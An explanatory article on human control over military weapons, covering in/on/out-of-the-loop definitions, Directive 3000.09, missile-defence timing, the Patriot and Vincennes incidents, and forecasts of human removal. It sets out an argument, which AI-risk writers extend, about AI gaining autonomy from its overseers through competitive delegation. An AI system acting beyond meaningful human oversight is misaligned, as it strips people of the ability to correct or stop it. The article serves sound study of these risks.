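# Decision speed and the removal of humans from military control loops

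## Human control over weapons: the terms and the argument in outline

An attack with a modern weapon requires decisions about whether anything is there, what it is, whether to strike it and when. Machines already make some of these decisions. The debate about human control over weapons concerns how many more they will make, and whether anyone will be able to stop a machine once it has begun. In the 2010s, military officers, arms-control scholars and campaigners argued that because machines react faster than people, a military that waits for human approval risks losing to one that does not. In their view, militaries that distrust each other would therefore take people out of the decision, perhaps against their own better judgement. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence later took up part of this reasoning, because it describes how AI systems could get the power to act by themselves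 from their owners, without having to escape from anyone.

Three terms describe a human's role in a weapon's attacks. A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each attack. An ordinary remotely piloted drone may hold its own course and its camera may follow a car, but a crew member must fire the missile. A human is *on the loop* when the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship. A human is *out of the loop* when the system attacks and no person can intervene in time. Israel's Harpy, a drone dating from the early 1990s, finds enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them without anyone confirming the target.

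The same machine can operate under more than one of these arrangements. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the person in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, uses the case to show how much the label depends on a military's orders.

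Control also depends on time. A supervisor with only a second or two to notice a mistake is nominally on the loop but in practice out of it. Requiring a person's approval may not give them real control either. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), she argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

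The debate also refers to a second loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a strategist, used it to describe combat. A pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is and what it will probably do, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it. By then the situation has changed, and the cycle starts again. If one side completes the cycle faster, the other keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. This is the popular version of Boyd's idea, and scholars dispute how well it represents him. Software can take over the cycle one stage at a time. A program that sorts drone video speeds up observing and orienting while a person still decides, but an autonomous weapon takes over the deciding as well.

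### Directive 3000.09

The most quoted definitions in this debate come from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which was issued on 21 November 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human" but otherwise keeps this criterion.

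The Pentagon calls weapons in that category operator-supervised if a person can override them. Semi-autonomous weapons fall outside the category and engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Just Security matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop. The match is rough, because an operator may approve a group of targets at once and leave the weapon to strike them one by one.

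Whatever a weapon's class, its commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force, and its developers must test it under realistic conditions. For an autonomous weapon, senior officials must also review and approve the project before development starts and again before troops receive the weapon. Supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt from this review if they fire at objects and not at people.

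The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires that a human always be in the loop, though people often misread it as doing one or the other. When the revised text came out, the Pentagon explained that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system and only sets requirements (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". There is little sign that the review has held any weapon back. In a follow-up that February, Breaking Defense (2023) cited a spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. It is unclear from the statement whether no project had met the conditions for review or officials had waived it. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, found that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy and called it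 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The standard therefore depends largely on the word "appropriate", which, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out, has never had a clear definition. In 2016, American diplomats defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level of judgement depends on the setting. The argument has some merit, since a ship's crew under missile attack has less time to think than a patrol in a town. But a standard that can permit anything from a person pulling the trigger to a drone acting on its own cannot be used to predict which arrangement a military will choose.

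The 2023 directive is also due for replacement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War, the Trump administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, to issue an update within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Military Times still cited the 2023 directive on 16 September, and no issued update was publicly known by early October.

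The memorandum hints at the direction by defining a controllable system as one whose operation and outcomes people can monitor and then correct, which is what a human on the loop does. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and require human supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, and a fail-safe that restores manual control. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft also stops short of requiring a person to approve each attack, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

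### What counts as selecting a target

In the definition, "engage" simply means to attack, but "select" is harder to interpret. The Pentagon's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether the operator or the drones selected them. The analysis leans towards the drones, because the human judgement concerned a formation that no longer exists, but the directive does not settle the question.

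The Harpy raises the same difficulty. Its crew chooses an area and a type of target, and the drone chooses the radar. Just Security regards it as arguably autonomous under the directive, because the Pentagon's repeated use of "particular" suggests that selecting a target means choosing a specific one. A looser reading, in which the crew selects "the radars in this valley" and the drone merely finds one, would avoid calling such an old weapon autonomous. But it would also allow a crew to select "the armed men in this town", and hardly any weapon would then count as selecting for itself.

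Another disagreement is whether a weapon's autonomy depends only on what it can do, as in the directive's definition, or also on the decision to let it do so, as Just Security argues. A 2021 United Nations report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating forces without any data link between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that it had operated fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The distinction between capability and permission matters for forecasts about human control. If a drone already has the capability and only policy keeps a person in the loop, removing the person may take no more than an order or a change of settings.

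Others want the definition to focus less on the munition. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, point out that software which merges sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike can "select and engage" in the directive's sense. A rule that covers only the drone would miss the software making the decision. This is a strong point, but their proposed definition doesn't match their explanation of it. The definition still requires that no human intervenes, while the explanation includes any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include a program that only recommends targets to an officer.

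Some writers instead distinguish automatic systems from autonomous ones. An automatic system repeats pre-programmed actions in a narrow, structured setting. The usual example is the shipboard gun that shoots down missiles. It tracks fast objects on a collision course and fires at them, and over open water few things other than missiles fit that description. An autonomous system, in this usage, has to cope with a setting its designers could not specify in advance. The Pentagon's test depends only on the operator's role, so a simple gun that picks its own targets counts as autonomous, just as a sophisticated one does.

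A gun at a military outpost that returns fire by itself meets only half of the definition of an automatic system. Microphones pick up a shot, a computer works out where it came from, and the gun fires at that spot. This program is simple enough to count as automatic, but the gun's surroundings are not narrow or structured, as the definition also requires. The shot might come from an attacker, a lost friendly patrol or a farmer scaring off dogs, and a child may be standing beside whoever fired.

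People also disagree about whether the gun selects its own targets. A defender of the gun would say that the shooter selected himself, or that the commander selected him in advance by deciding that anyone who fires on the outpost is a target. But the commander chose only a rule, which is much less specific than a particular formation of tanks, and no operator chose this person. Under Directive 3000.09 the gun is therefore best classed as an autonomous weapon, operator-supervised if a soldier can switch it off. The exemption for defensive systems would not cover it, because it fires at people. If it returns fire within half a second, the soldier with the switch is out of the loop for the first burst, even if the manual describes his role differently.

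The example suggests that the Pentagon's test is more useful than the distinction between automatic and autonomous, at least for an argument about who decides, because a crude machine can remove a person from a decision as completely as an advanced one.

### The argument in six premises

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on how US forces choose targets, but did not announce it. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the document contrasts present systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones, in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational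 decisions, but this describes current practice and does not contradict the forecast. The reasoning behind such forecasts, as extended by writers on AI risk, has six premises.

1. In some engagements a machine can act in time and a person cannot. If a missile arrives before anyone has understood the warning, a rule that a human must approve each shot leaves the target undefended.

2. Such engagements will spread beyond missile defence. As weapons become faster and more numerous, and as jamming cuts the links between drones and their pilots, more kinds of fighting will leave no room for human approval, attacks included.

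3. The side that decides faster gains an advantage. This is the OODA loop put to use, and it covers cases where a person could act in time but a machine would act sooner.

4. Rivals who cannot trust each other's restraint will therefore delegate, meaning that they will give machines the authority to take decisions that people took before. Each might prefer that both sides keep humans in the loop. Neither can be sure that the other is doing so, and neither wants to be the one that waited.

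5. Forces acting without human approval can escalate by interacting. One side's system responds to a movement, the other side's system responds to the response, and fighting starts or spreads faster than people can intervene, an outcome that writers call flash war.

6. The same pressure will apply to more general AI. Some owners will give their systems autonomy even if others keep theirs confined, that is, restricted so that they cannot act on the world by themselves.

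Some of these premises could be true even if others are false. Human reactions could be too slow for missile defence but fast enough for nearly everything else. Rivalry pushes militaries to delegate only if they believe that speed brings an advantage, though a false belief would be enough. Escalation between automated forces requires both sides to have delegated, but they could have done so to save money or make up for a shortage of pilots rather than out of fear. Extending the argument to general AI does not require a flash war, because the extension depends on why people hand over authority rather than on how their weapons then interact.

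## Missile defence and the limits of human reaction time

The first premise is that a machine can sometimes act in time when a person cannot. The best case for it is a warship under attack from a missile that flies just above the waves, because the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which the ship's radar can first detect it is about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres. (The 4.12 allows for the atmosphere bending radar waves slightly downwards.) For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, this gives

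4.12 × (√20 + √5) = 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24) ≈ 28 km.

A missile flying at 900 m/s, well over twice the speed of sound, covers 28 km in about 31 seconds. A ship's crew cannot spend all of that time deciding whether to fire, because the radar needs time to confirm that the echo is a real object on a threatening course, and whatever the ship fires needs time to reach the missile. If these steps take 20 seconds, an assumed figure, 11 seconds remain for a person to decide. If four missiles arrive together, that leaves less than three seconds for each. An officer could approve firing at all four with a single order, but would then have little time to check any of them.

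The result depends heavily on the missile's speed. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile takes 92 seconds to arrive. On the same assumption, that leaves a person 72 seconds, or 18 for each of four missiles, so a trained operator could plausibly approve every shot. Raising the radar helps less, since doubling its height to 40 m adds only about eight seconds against the fast missile. A radar on an aircraft at 5,000 m could in principle detect the same missile from 300 km, more than five minutes away, but the ship would need an aircraft overhead at all times and a data link that worked under jamming. Human approval is therefore impractical only when the missiles are fast or numerous and the ship has to rely on its own radar. This is enough to support the first premise, which claims only that such engagements exist.

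### How the defensive systems divide the work

Phalanx, a gun the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, leaves the least to the operator. It fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles that have come close to the ship. According to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), the Navy describes Phalanx as able to autonomously search for, evaluate, track and engage a target, then assess the kill. C-RAM is a land version that American forces took to bases in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. According to an Army publication, a human operator certifies the target before C-RAM fires. This would put a person in the loop, but the operator has to certify the target almost instantly.

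Israel's Iron Dome also requires an operator to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Its radar detects a rocket or shell, its computer recommends a response within a split second, and the operator must decide at once.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a much larger area and can run at different levels of automation. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Aegis automatically classifies targets and matches weapons to them, and at higher levels of automation it can also handle the firing sequence.

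The Army's Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise an engagement before it fires, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. He argues that a high level of automation was reasonable for nuclear war, but that Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles because those engagements were too fast and complex for a person to direct.

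Iron Dome launches an interceptor only if the operator acts, so a rocket may land if the operator freezes, whereas Patriot in automatic mode launches unless the operator stops it. In both cases, the operator has little time to check whether the computer is right. Human Rights Watch concluded that human involvement in automatic defences, where it exists at all, is limited to accepting or overriding the computer's plan "in a matter of seconds". It quoted Peter Singer, who writes on robotic warfare, as saying that a C-RAM operator has only half a second to exercise a veto and that few are willing to challenge the machine. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to trust an automated system even when the evidence contradicts it.

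Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, and Singer's half-second is a description, not an experimental result. But people who weren't campaigning for one describe the time limit similarly. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* uses short-range missile defence as its example of a human on the loop, "where there's no time for a human to react".

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

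During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, shot down on 22 March. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had fired under its rules for self-defence. He said the incident had several causes, including the failure of the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

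According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats and neglected both the threats specific to Iraq and how to recognise false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

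The ministry also described the crew as "operating autonomously". FlightGlobal (2004) connected the phrase with the battery's communications equipment, so it probably means that the crew was working without its usual links to other units. It does not show that the weapon fired by itself. The inquiry's account suggests that people decided to fire, relying on the machine's wrong classification.

According to Hawley, commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. About ten days after the loss of the Tornado, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher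 fired, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

US Central Command attributed the loss to operators at two batteries and a command centre who all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Hawley's account is compatible with this, but he adds that the officer in charge had not meant to fire yet. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

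The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's "largely automatic" way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With about 60 Patriot units monitoring those flights, there were millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very low error rate could lead to deaths. The board also blamed weak communication between air-defence units and a friend-or-foe identification system that had already performed badly in many exercises. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

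In the system's favour, the same investigation found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused any damage or deaths. The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, a rate that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable, but only a tiny fraction of the flights that the batteries could have fired on.

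Major General Michael Vane, who asked the laboratory to investigate, worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and their "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. In an email that Hawley quotes, Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do such a job reliably. People who have watched a machine succeed for weeks stop checking it. They notice faults later than someone operating the weapon directly would, and they lose the practice they need to take over. The Army worsened the problem after 1991 by reducing crews' training and experience. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if its manual specifies otherwise.

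After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This restored human approval, but Hawley judged that it also effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. Patriot's record therefore supports the first premise, although it also shows how dangerous firing without human approval can be.

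### USS Vincennes

An even deadlier mistake had occurred 15 years earlier, even though people made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from an airfield that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. They sent repeated warnings, received no answer and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

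According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That is 20 times as long as the 11 seconds in the calculation above, although he was also directing a battle against the gunboats. Aegis had supplied accurate data. When the ship fired, its computers showed the aircraft at nearly 13,000 feet and climbing, but several crew members believed it was descending towards them, and one remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quoted the investigators' conclusion that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role".

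The investigators thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his combat system. Automation might have prevented the crew's misreading of the altitude, which the system had measured correctly, but Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. In his review of the investigation, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff stressed that identifying the type of aircraft still required human judgement. He also doubted that the altitude error had been decisive, because the aircraft was still heading straight for the ship and not answering. An automatic weapon with a rule to fire at unidentified aircraft that behaved this way could have made the same mistake.

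An officer on the Vincennes told the captain that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, two crew members judged it to be a civilian flight. Their captain decided that it posed no threat, partly because its course did not bring it close to his ship. The time limit does not fully explain the error, because people working under much the same limit reached different conclusions.

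*Machine Failing* puts much of the blame on decisions that engineers and procurement officials had made years before. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The ship had no such display, so during combat operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. There may also have been a mix-up over track numbers, the labels that Aegis gives to radar contacts. The system apparently gave the airliner a new number, and its old one went to an American military aircraft coming in to land on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received the altitude of an aircraft that really was descending. The official timeline gives this theory some support, because it records an operator calling up the old number for five seconds shortly before the ship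 fired, when that number belonged to a contact 110 nautical miles away.

If this diagnosis is right, people sometimes seem too slow only because a machine presents information badly, and the remedy is a better display. This is quite plausible for the Vincennes, whose crew had several minutes and could have used a clear signal that the aircraft was climbing, but much less plausible for a crew with three seconds per missile.

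### Whether missile defence is a special case

These defences do a narrow job, so they provide limited evidence about other kinds of fighting. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that the systems are fixed in place or mounted on ships and trailers and fire at inanimate targets, which is partly why they usually count as automatic rather than autonomous. A ship's crew must also respond before the missile arrives, whereas a force planning an attack can often choose when to strike and take longer to check the target.

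The 2003 incidents weaken part of this objection. Patriot was supposed to fire at missiles, but many friendly aircraft were also flying over Iraq, and misclassifying one as a missile was enough for a system restricted to targeting objects to attack people.

Critics of autonomous weapons also reply that missile defence has set a precedent. Human Rights Watch calls the automatic systems "one step on the road" to autonomy, and the Pentagon's directive exempts supervised defences from its review by senior officials. Altmann and Sauer add that some advanced systems already fire back at the source of an attack, which blurs the line between defence and offence. But for a long time the precedent had limited effect. By 2012 the US Navy had used Phalanx for more than 30 years, yet a person still made the final decision to fire from an American drone. Militaries could evidently accept automatic fire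 in one setting without accepting it in others, at least while they had time to wait for approval.

Patriot crews had an off switch, legal authority over the weapon and, in the Tornado's case, about a minute to act, yet they still failed to catch the machine's mistakes. Their failure casts doubt on having a human on the loop as a safeguard, which officials often propose for weapons well beyond missile defence. Hawley thinks militaries need automation against large numbers of ballistic missiles arriving at once, but he argues that crews must accept that the system can be wrong and must practise on difficult cases. The Army's inquiry had criticised their training for relying on "rote drills". Hawley reports that after the Army changed that training, crews in operational tests still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

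## The forecast that humans would move from in the loop to on the loop to out of it

The second premise is that engagements too fast for human approval will become common, in attack as well as defence. Officers, planners and scholars made several versions of this forecast between 2001 and 2017. They disagreed about how far the human role would shrink, and while some were simply predicting the change, others were planning for it or warning about it.

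### The forecasts from 2001 to 2017

Adams (2001), a retired US Army lieutenant colonel who had specialised in military intelligence, made one of the earliest and most sweeping versions of this forecast. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, he argued that the weapons then on the horizon would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. He also expected computerised forces to produce more data than anyone could absorb, so people would struggle to intervene even where they had the authority. Humans would still make the initial policy decisions about a war, but their authority over the machines fighting it would be largely symbolic, which would leave them out of the loop in nearly all combat. Adams meant this as a warning, and thought armed forces might not want such a future but probably couldn't avoid it. *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal,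 published the essay and reprinted it in 2011.

Official planners were more cautious. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* (2007) called for robots to operate more independently, but one of its goals was to standardise "positive control measures" for unmanned systems and their weapons. The planners considered obstacles the most important near-term technical problem for vehicles. A ground robot that can't tell a wall of grass from a wall of granite can't determine whether to drive through it or around it. The planners also worried that an enemy could divert or capture a vehicle through an insecure command link, and that the operators of bomb-disposal robots had to stay close to the danger. These concerns were reasons to let robots move and handle objects by themselves, but not to let them choose whom to attack.

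The US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that by 2047 technology would cut the time to complete an OODA loop to microseconds or nanoseconds, so that an aircraft would in effect just perceive and act. Humans would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions", and AI would be able to make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input. The plan's last stage, labelled "full autonomy", runs from fiscal year 2025 to 2047 and includes automatic attacks on targets, as well as swarms directed by a few operators.

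The forecast goes no further than putting humans on the loop. They would monitor operations and could instantly override an aircraft or change its level of autonomy, even in the middle of a mission. The planners also said that machines could make lethal decisions only after political and military leaders had resolved the legal and ethical questions, including who would be responsible for mistakes. They recommended starting that discussion soon, so that policy would guide the technology rather than follow it.

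The promised override is hard to reconcile with the promised speed. People need about a quarter of a second, or 250,000 microseconds, just to press a button when a light comes on. A supervisor could not veto a decision that takes one microsecond, but could limit the aircraft's options beforehand or stop its next attack.

The predicted speed is also misleading, because only the computing could be that fast. A radar pulse takes 100 microseconds to travel to an aircraft 15 km away and back, and a missile flying at 900 m/s would need about 17 seconds to reach it. If the missile can be called off in flight, a supervisor might have several of those seconds to do it.

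The planners based the forecast partly on a list of ten assumptions, including that industry would deliver the technology in time and that the Air Force could afford the plan. The US Air Force's *RPA Vector*, which replaced the Flight Plan on 17 February 2014, balanced the earlier ambitions against "the reality of constrained resources". It covered only the period to 2038 and called the aircraft "remotely piloted" rather than "unmanned". Most of the concepts it listed under autonomy concern how one crew could control several aircraft, for example on transit flights. This is narrower than full autonomy and keeps a person in charge of the group, but the change may have been due more to budgets than to a new view of human control.

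Air Force officers used the language of loops for flying aircraft as well as for firing weapons. When the service released a later plan for small drones, Colonel Brandon Baker, its director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, said that the service needed to take the man out of the loop and put him on the loop. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he meant that one pilot should oversee a fleet instead of flying a single aircraft, and that a human would still decide on airstrikes. A human who makes those decisions is still in the loop by the definitions used for weapons.

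In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), the American law professors Anderson and Waxman gave the most detailed account of how the change might happen. They predicted that lethal autonomous machines "will inevitably enter the future battlefield", but "one small step at a time". They set no date and acknowledged that the US military had no known plans to take people out of the decision to fire from a drone.

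Part of their argument starts with air combat. An uncrewed fighter can turn harder than a human body can stand, and it may have to manoeuvre too quickly for anyone to control in detail. Its weapons might then have to work at the same speed, especially against an automated enemy aircraft. Because modern fighters also attack ground targets, automation designed for air combat may carry over to ground attack.

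This is a specific way automatic fire could spread, but the last step is weak. Because a parked truck doesn't dodge, an aircraft that fires automatically at other aircraft could still wait for approval before bombing the truck. Sharing the same equipment makes it easy, but not necessary, to extend automatic fire to ground targets.

Their other main example is a small armed robot that scouts for peacekeepers in a city. At first it looks for enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In the next version the robot starts the attack itself and the operator can only veto it. Then it becomes clear that an enemy could jam or hack the link between the robot and its operator. One response is to cut the link and leave the robot to its own programming, which takes the human out of the loop.

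Anderson and Waxman used the forecast to argue that, because autonomous weapons were coming anyway, and gradually, a treaty banning them would not work and the United States should instead help shape the norms for their use. They also warned that another country might sell a weapon that shoots at anyone firing but takes no account of civilians nearby. Robert Work, as Deputy Secretary of Defense, later raised the same concern about less scrupulous rivals.

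Much of the forecast depends on the word "inevitably". They supported it by citing general pressures, such as better sensors, faster operations and the political wish to protect soldiers and civilians, rather than cases of militaries removing people from the decision to attack. To their credit, they also cited Werner Dahm, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, who had argued in the Wall Street Journal that February that humans were unlikely to leave military targeting in the foreseeable future.

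By 2017 some writers were looking beyond human supervision. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, wrote about "hyperwar", a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, quotes their definition in *Hyperwar*. It attributes nearly instantaneous responses to the absence of people. But their definition isn't evidence that wars will be fought this way, and Husain had a commercial interest in the idea. The think tank itself expected less delegation, with machines making tactical decisions and people making strategic ones.

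Later military writing repeated the forecast more tentatively. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, from Marine Corps University, suggests that human decisions "may be almost entirely absent" from the loop, but also cites Marine doctrine that a military decision is more than a mathematical computation. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* gives a different reason for the same outcome: machines that match or exceed human thinking in every way. If such machines existed, people might lose their role even when they had plenty of time to decide.

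Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, reported a similar idea in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Some strategists in the People's Liberation Army expected that combat would become too fast for human minds and that people would have to leave most decisions to machines, putting humans largely out of the loop, as Adams had also predicted. Kania's report is good evidence that Chinese officers were discussing the possibility, but weaker evidence of Chinese policy, because an officer's essay in a military journal, including Adams's, doesn't commit an army to anything.

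The predictions that people would lose nearly all control therefore came mainly from individuals. American planners at most described human supervision with an override, so citing the Flight Plan as an official forecast of weapons beyond human control overstates what its planners predicted. Its timetable is still hard to test because the final stage has only just begun.

### Reaction time, workload and communications

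One sentence in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* gives three reasons for more autonomy. Autonomy would reduce the number of people needed, the reliance on fast and permanent communications links, and the time needed for each decision. Most of the forecasts also combine these reasons, but the reasons apply in different situations and don't all lead to the same human role.

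Reaction time matters when a target will do harm or escape within seconds. Hiring more operators doesn't help, because each of them is just as slow. This pressure can also remove a person from the supervisory role, by leaving too little time even for a veto.

But machines are faster at some tasks than at others. The US Air Force noted in 2009 that target recognition usually worked by matching sensor data to templates, and that it became more complex and took longer as the number of target types and conditions grew. Machines therefore likely have the greatest speed advantage over humans against a few familiar targets in a simple setting, such as missiles over open water.

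Human control depends on communications even when there is plenty of time to decide. A drone may circle for hours before it attacks, but if the enemy jams its link, the operator cannot approve or veto a strike. The operator then goes from in the loop to out of it without passing through a supervisory stage. Links are also expensive. The US Air Force estimated that commercial satellite links for 50 continuous drone patrols would cost about $25 million a year.

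Giving the weapon more autonomy is only one response to jamming. The 2007 planners wanted to secure the links. The 2009 planners also wanted to keep crewed aircraft available in case the links failed or leaders lacked "the political will to use autonomous strikes". A drone can also operate with only occasional contact. Anderson and Waxman mention stealthy surveillance drones that received short bursts of commands, each of which triggered a preprogrammed routine. A drone that loses contact could also abandon the attack and fly home.

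A weapon that flies without a link doesn't have to choose its own target. An operator can select a particular bridge before launch, and the weapon can then strike it without further contact. Jamming is a reason to delegate the choice only when the weapon has to find its target after losing the link, as it might when hunting mobile launchers. Even then, an autonomous weapon can still be vulnerable to jamming. The US Air Force pointed out that its drones relied heavily on GPS, whose weak signal an enemy can also jam.

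### How many machines one person can control

The effect of workload can be worked out with simple arithmetic. Suppose a swarm of drones finds 12 targets a minute and a person needs 20 seconds to approve each attack. The approvals then take 240 seconds of work every minute, and each operator can supply 60:

operators needed = (12 × 20) / 60 = 4.

Four operators is the bare minimum, because all of them would have to work without a pause. In a standard queueing model, where target arrivals and approval times vary randomly around these averages, the queue for four operators keeps growing. A fifth operator reduces the average wait to about 11 seconds, and a sixth to about three. The minimum rises in proportion to the number of targets, so a force that finds 120 a minute needs at least 40 operators.

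A military that wants many more drones but can't train many more operators therefore has a reason to give up individual approval, even if no target is about to escape. But some of the savings in operators don't require machines to choose targets. In 2009 the US Air Force expected that letting one operator control several aircraft would cut the staff needed by up to 40% on transit flights, which only move aircraft from one place to another.

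Supervision with a veto seems to need fewer people than approval because operators look at most targets for less time, but that would also reduce the number needed to approve attacks. Suppose ten of the 12 targets are obvious enough for an operator to check in four seconds each, while the other two still need 20. The work falls to (10 × 4) + (2 × 20) = 80 seconds a minute, which two operators can manage whether they are approving attacks or supervising with a veto.

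The main difference between approval and veto is that a weapon that needs approval won't attack a target nobody has examined, while a weapon subject only to a veto will. A shortage of operators therefore slows attacks under an approval system, but only reduces checking under a veto system. This allows a military that relies on vetoes to manage with few people, but it also makes the number of people watching a swarm a poor measure of how well they control it.

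A veto is useful only if the operator has time to judge the target before the weapon fires. If each drone reports its target and attacks ten seconds later, an operator can't finish checking either of the two doubtful targets, which take 20 seconds each. More operators wouldn't help, because checking a doubtful target would still take one of them 20 seconds. A 30-second delay would be long enough, even if a target had to wait up to ten seconds for an operator.

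*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that supervision turns into "rubber-stamping" under realistic conditions, partly because people trust the machine too much and partly because they have too little time. The experience of Patriot crews supports the point about trust. But with a ten-second delay, even a perfectly attentive and sceptical operator would fail to check the doubtful targets.

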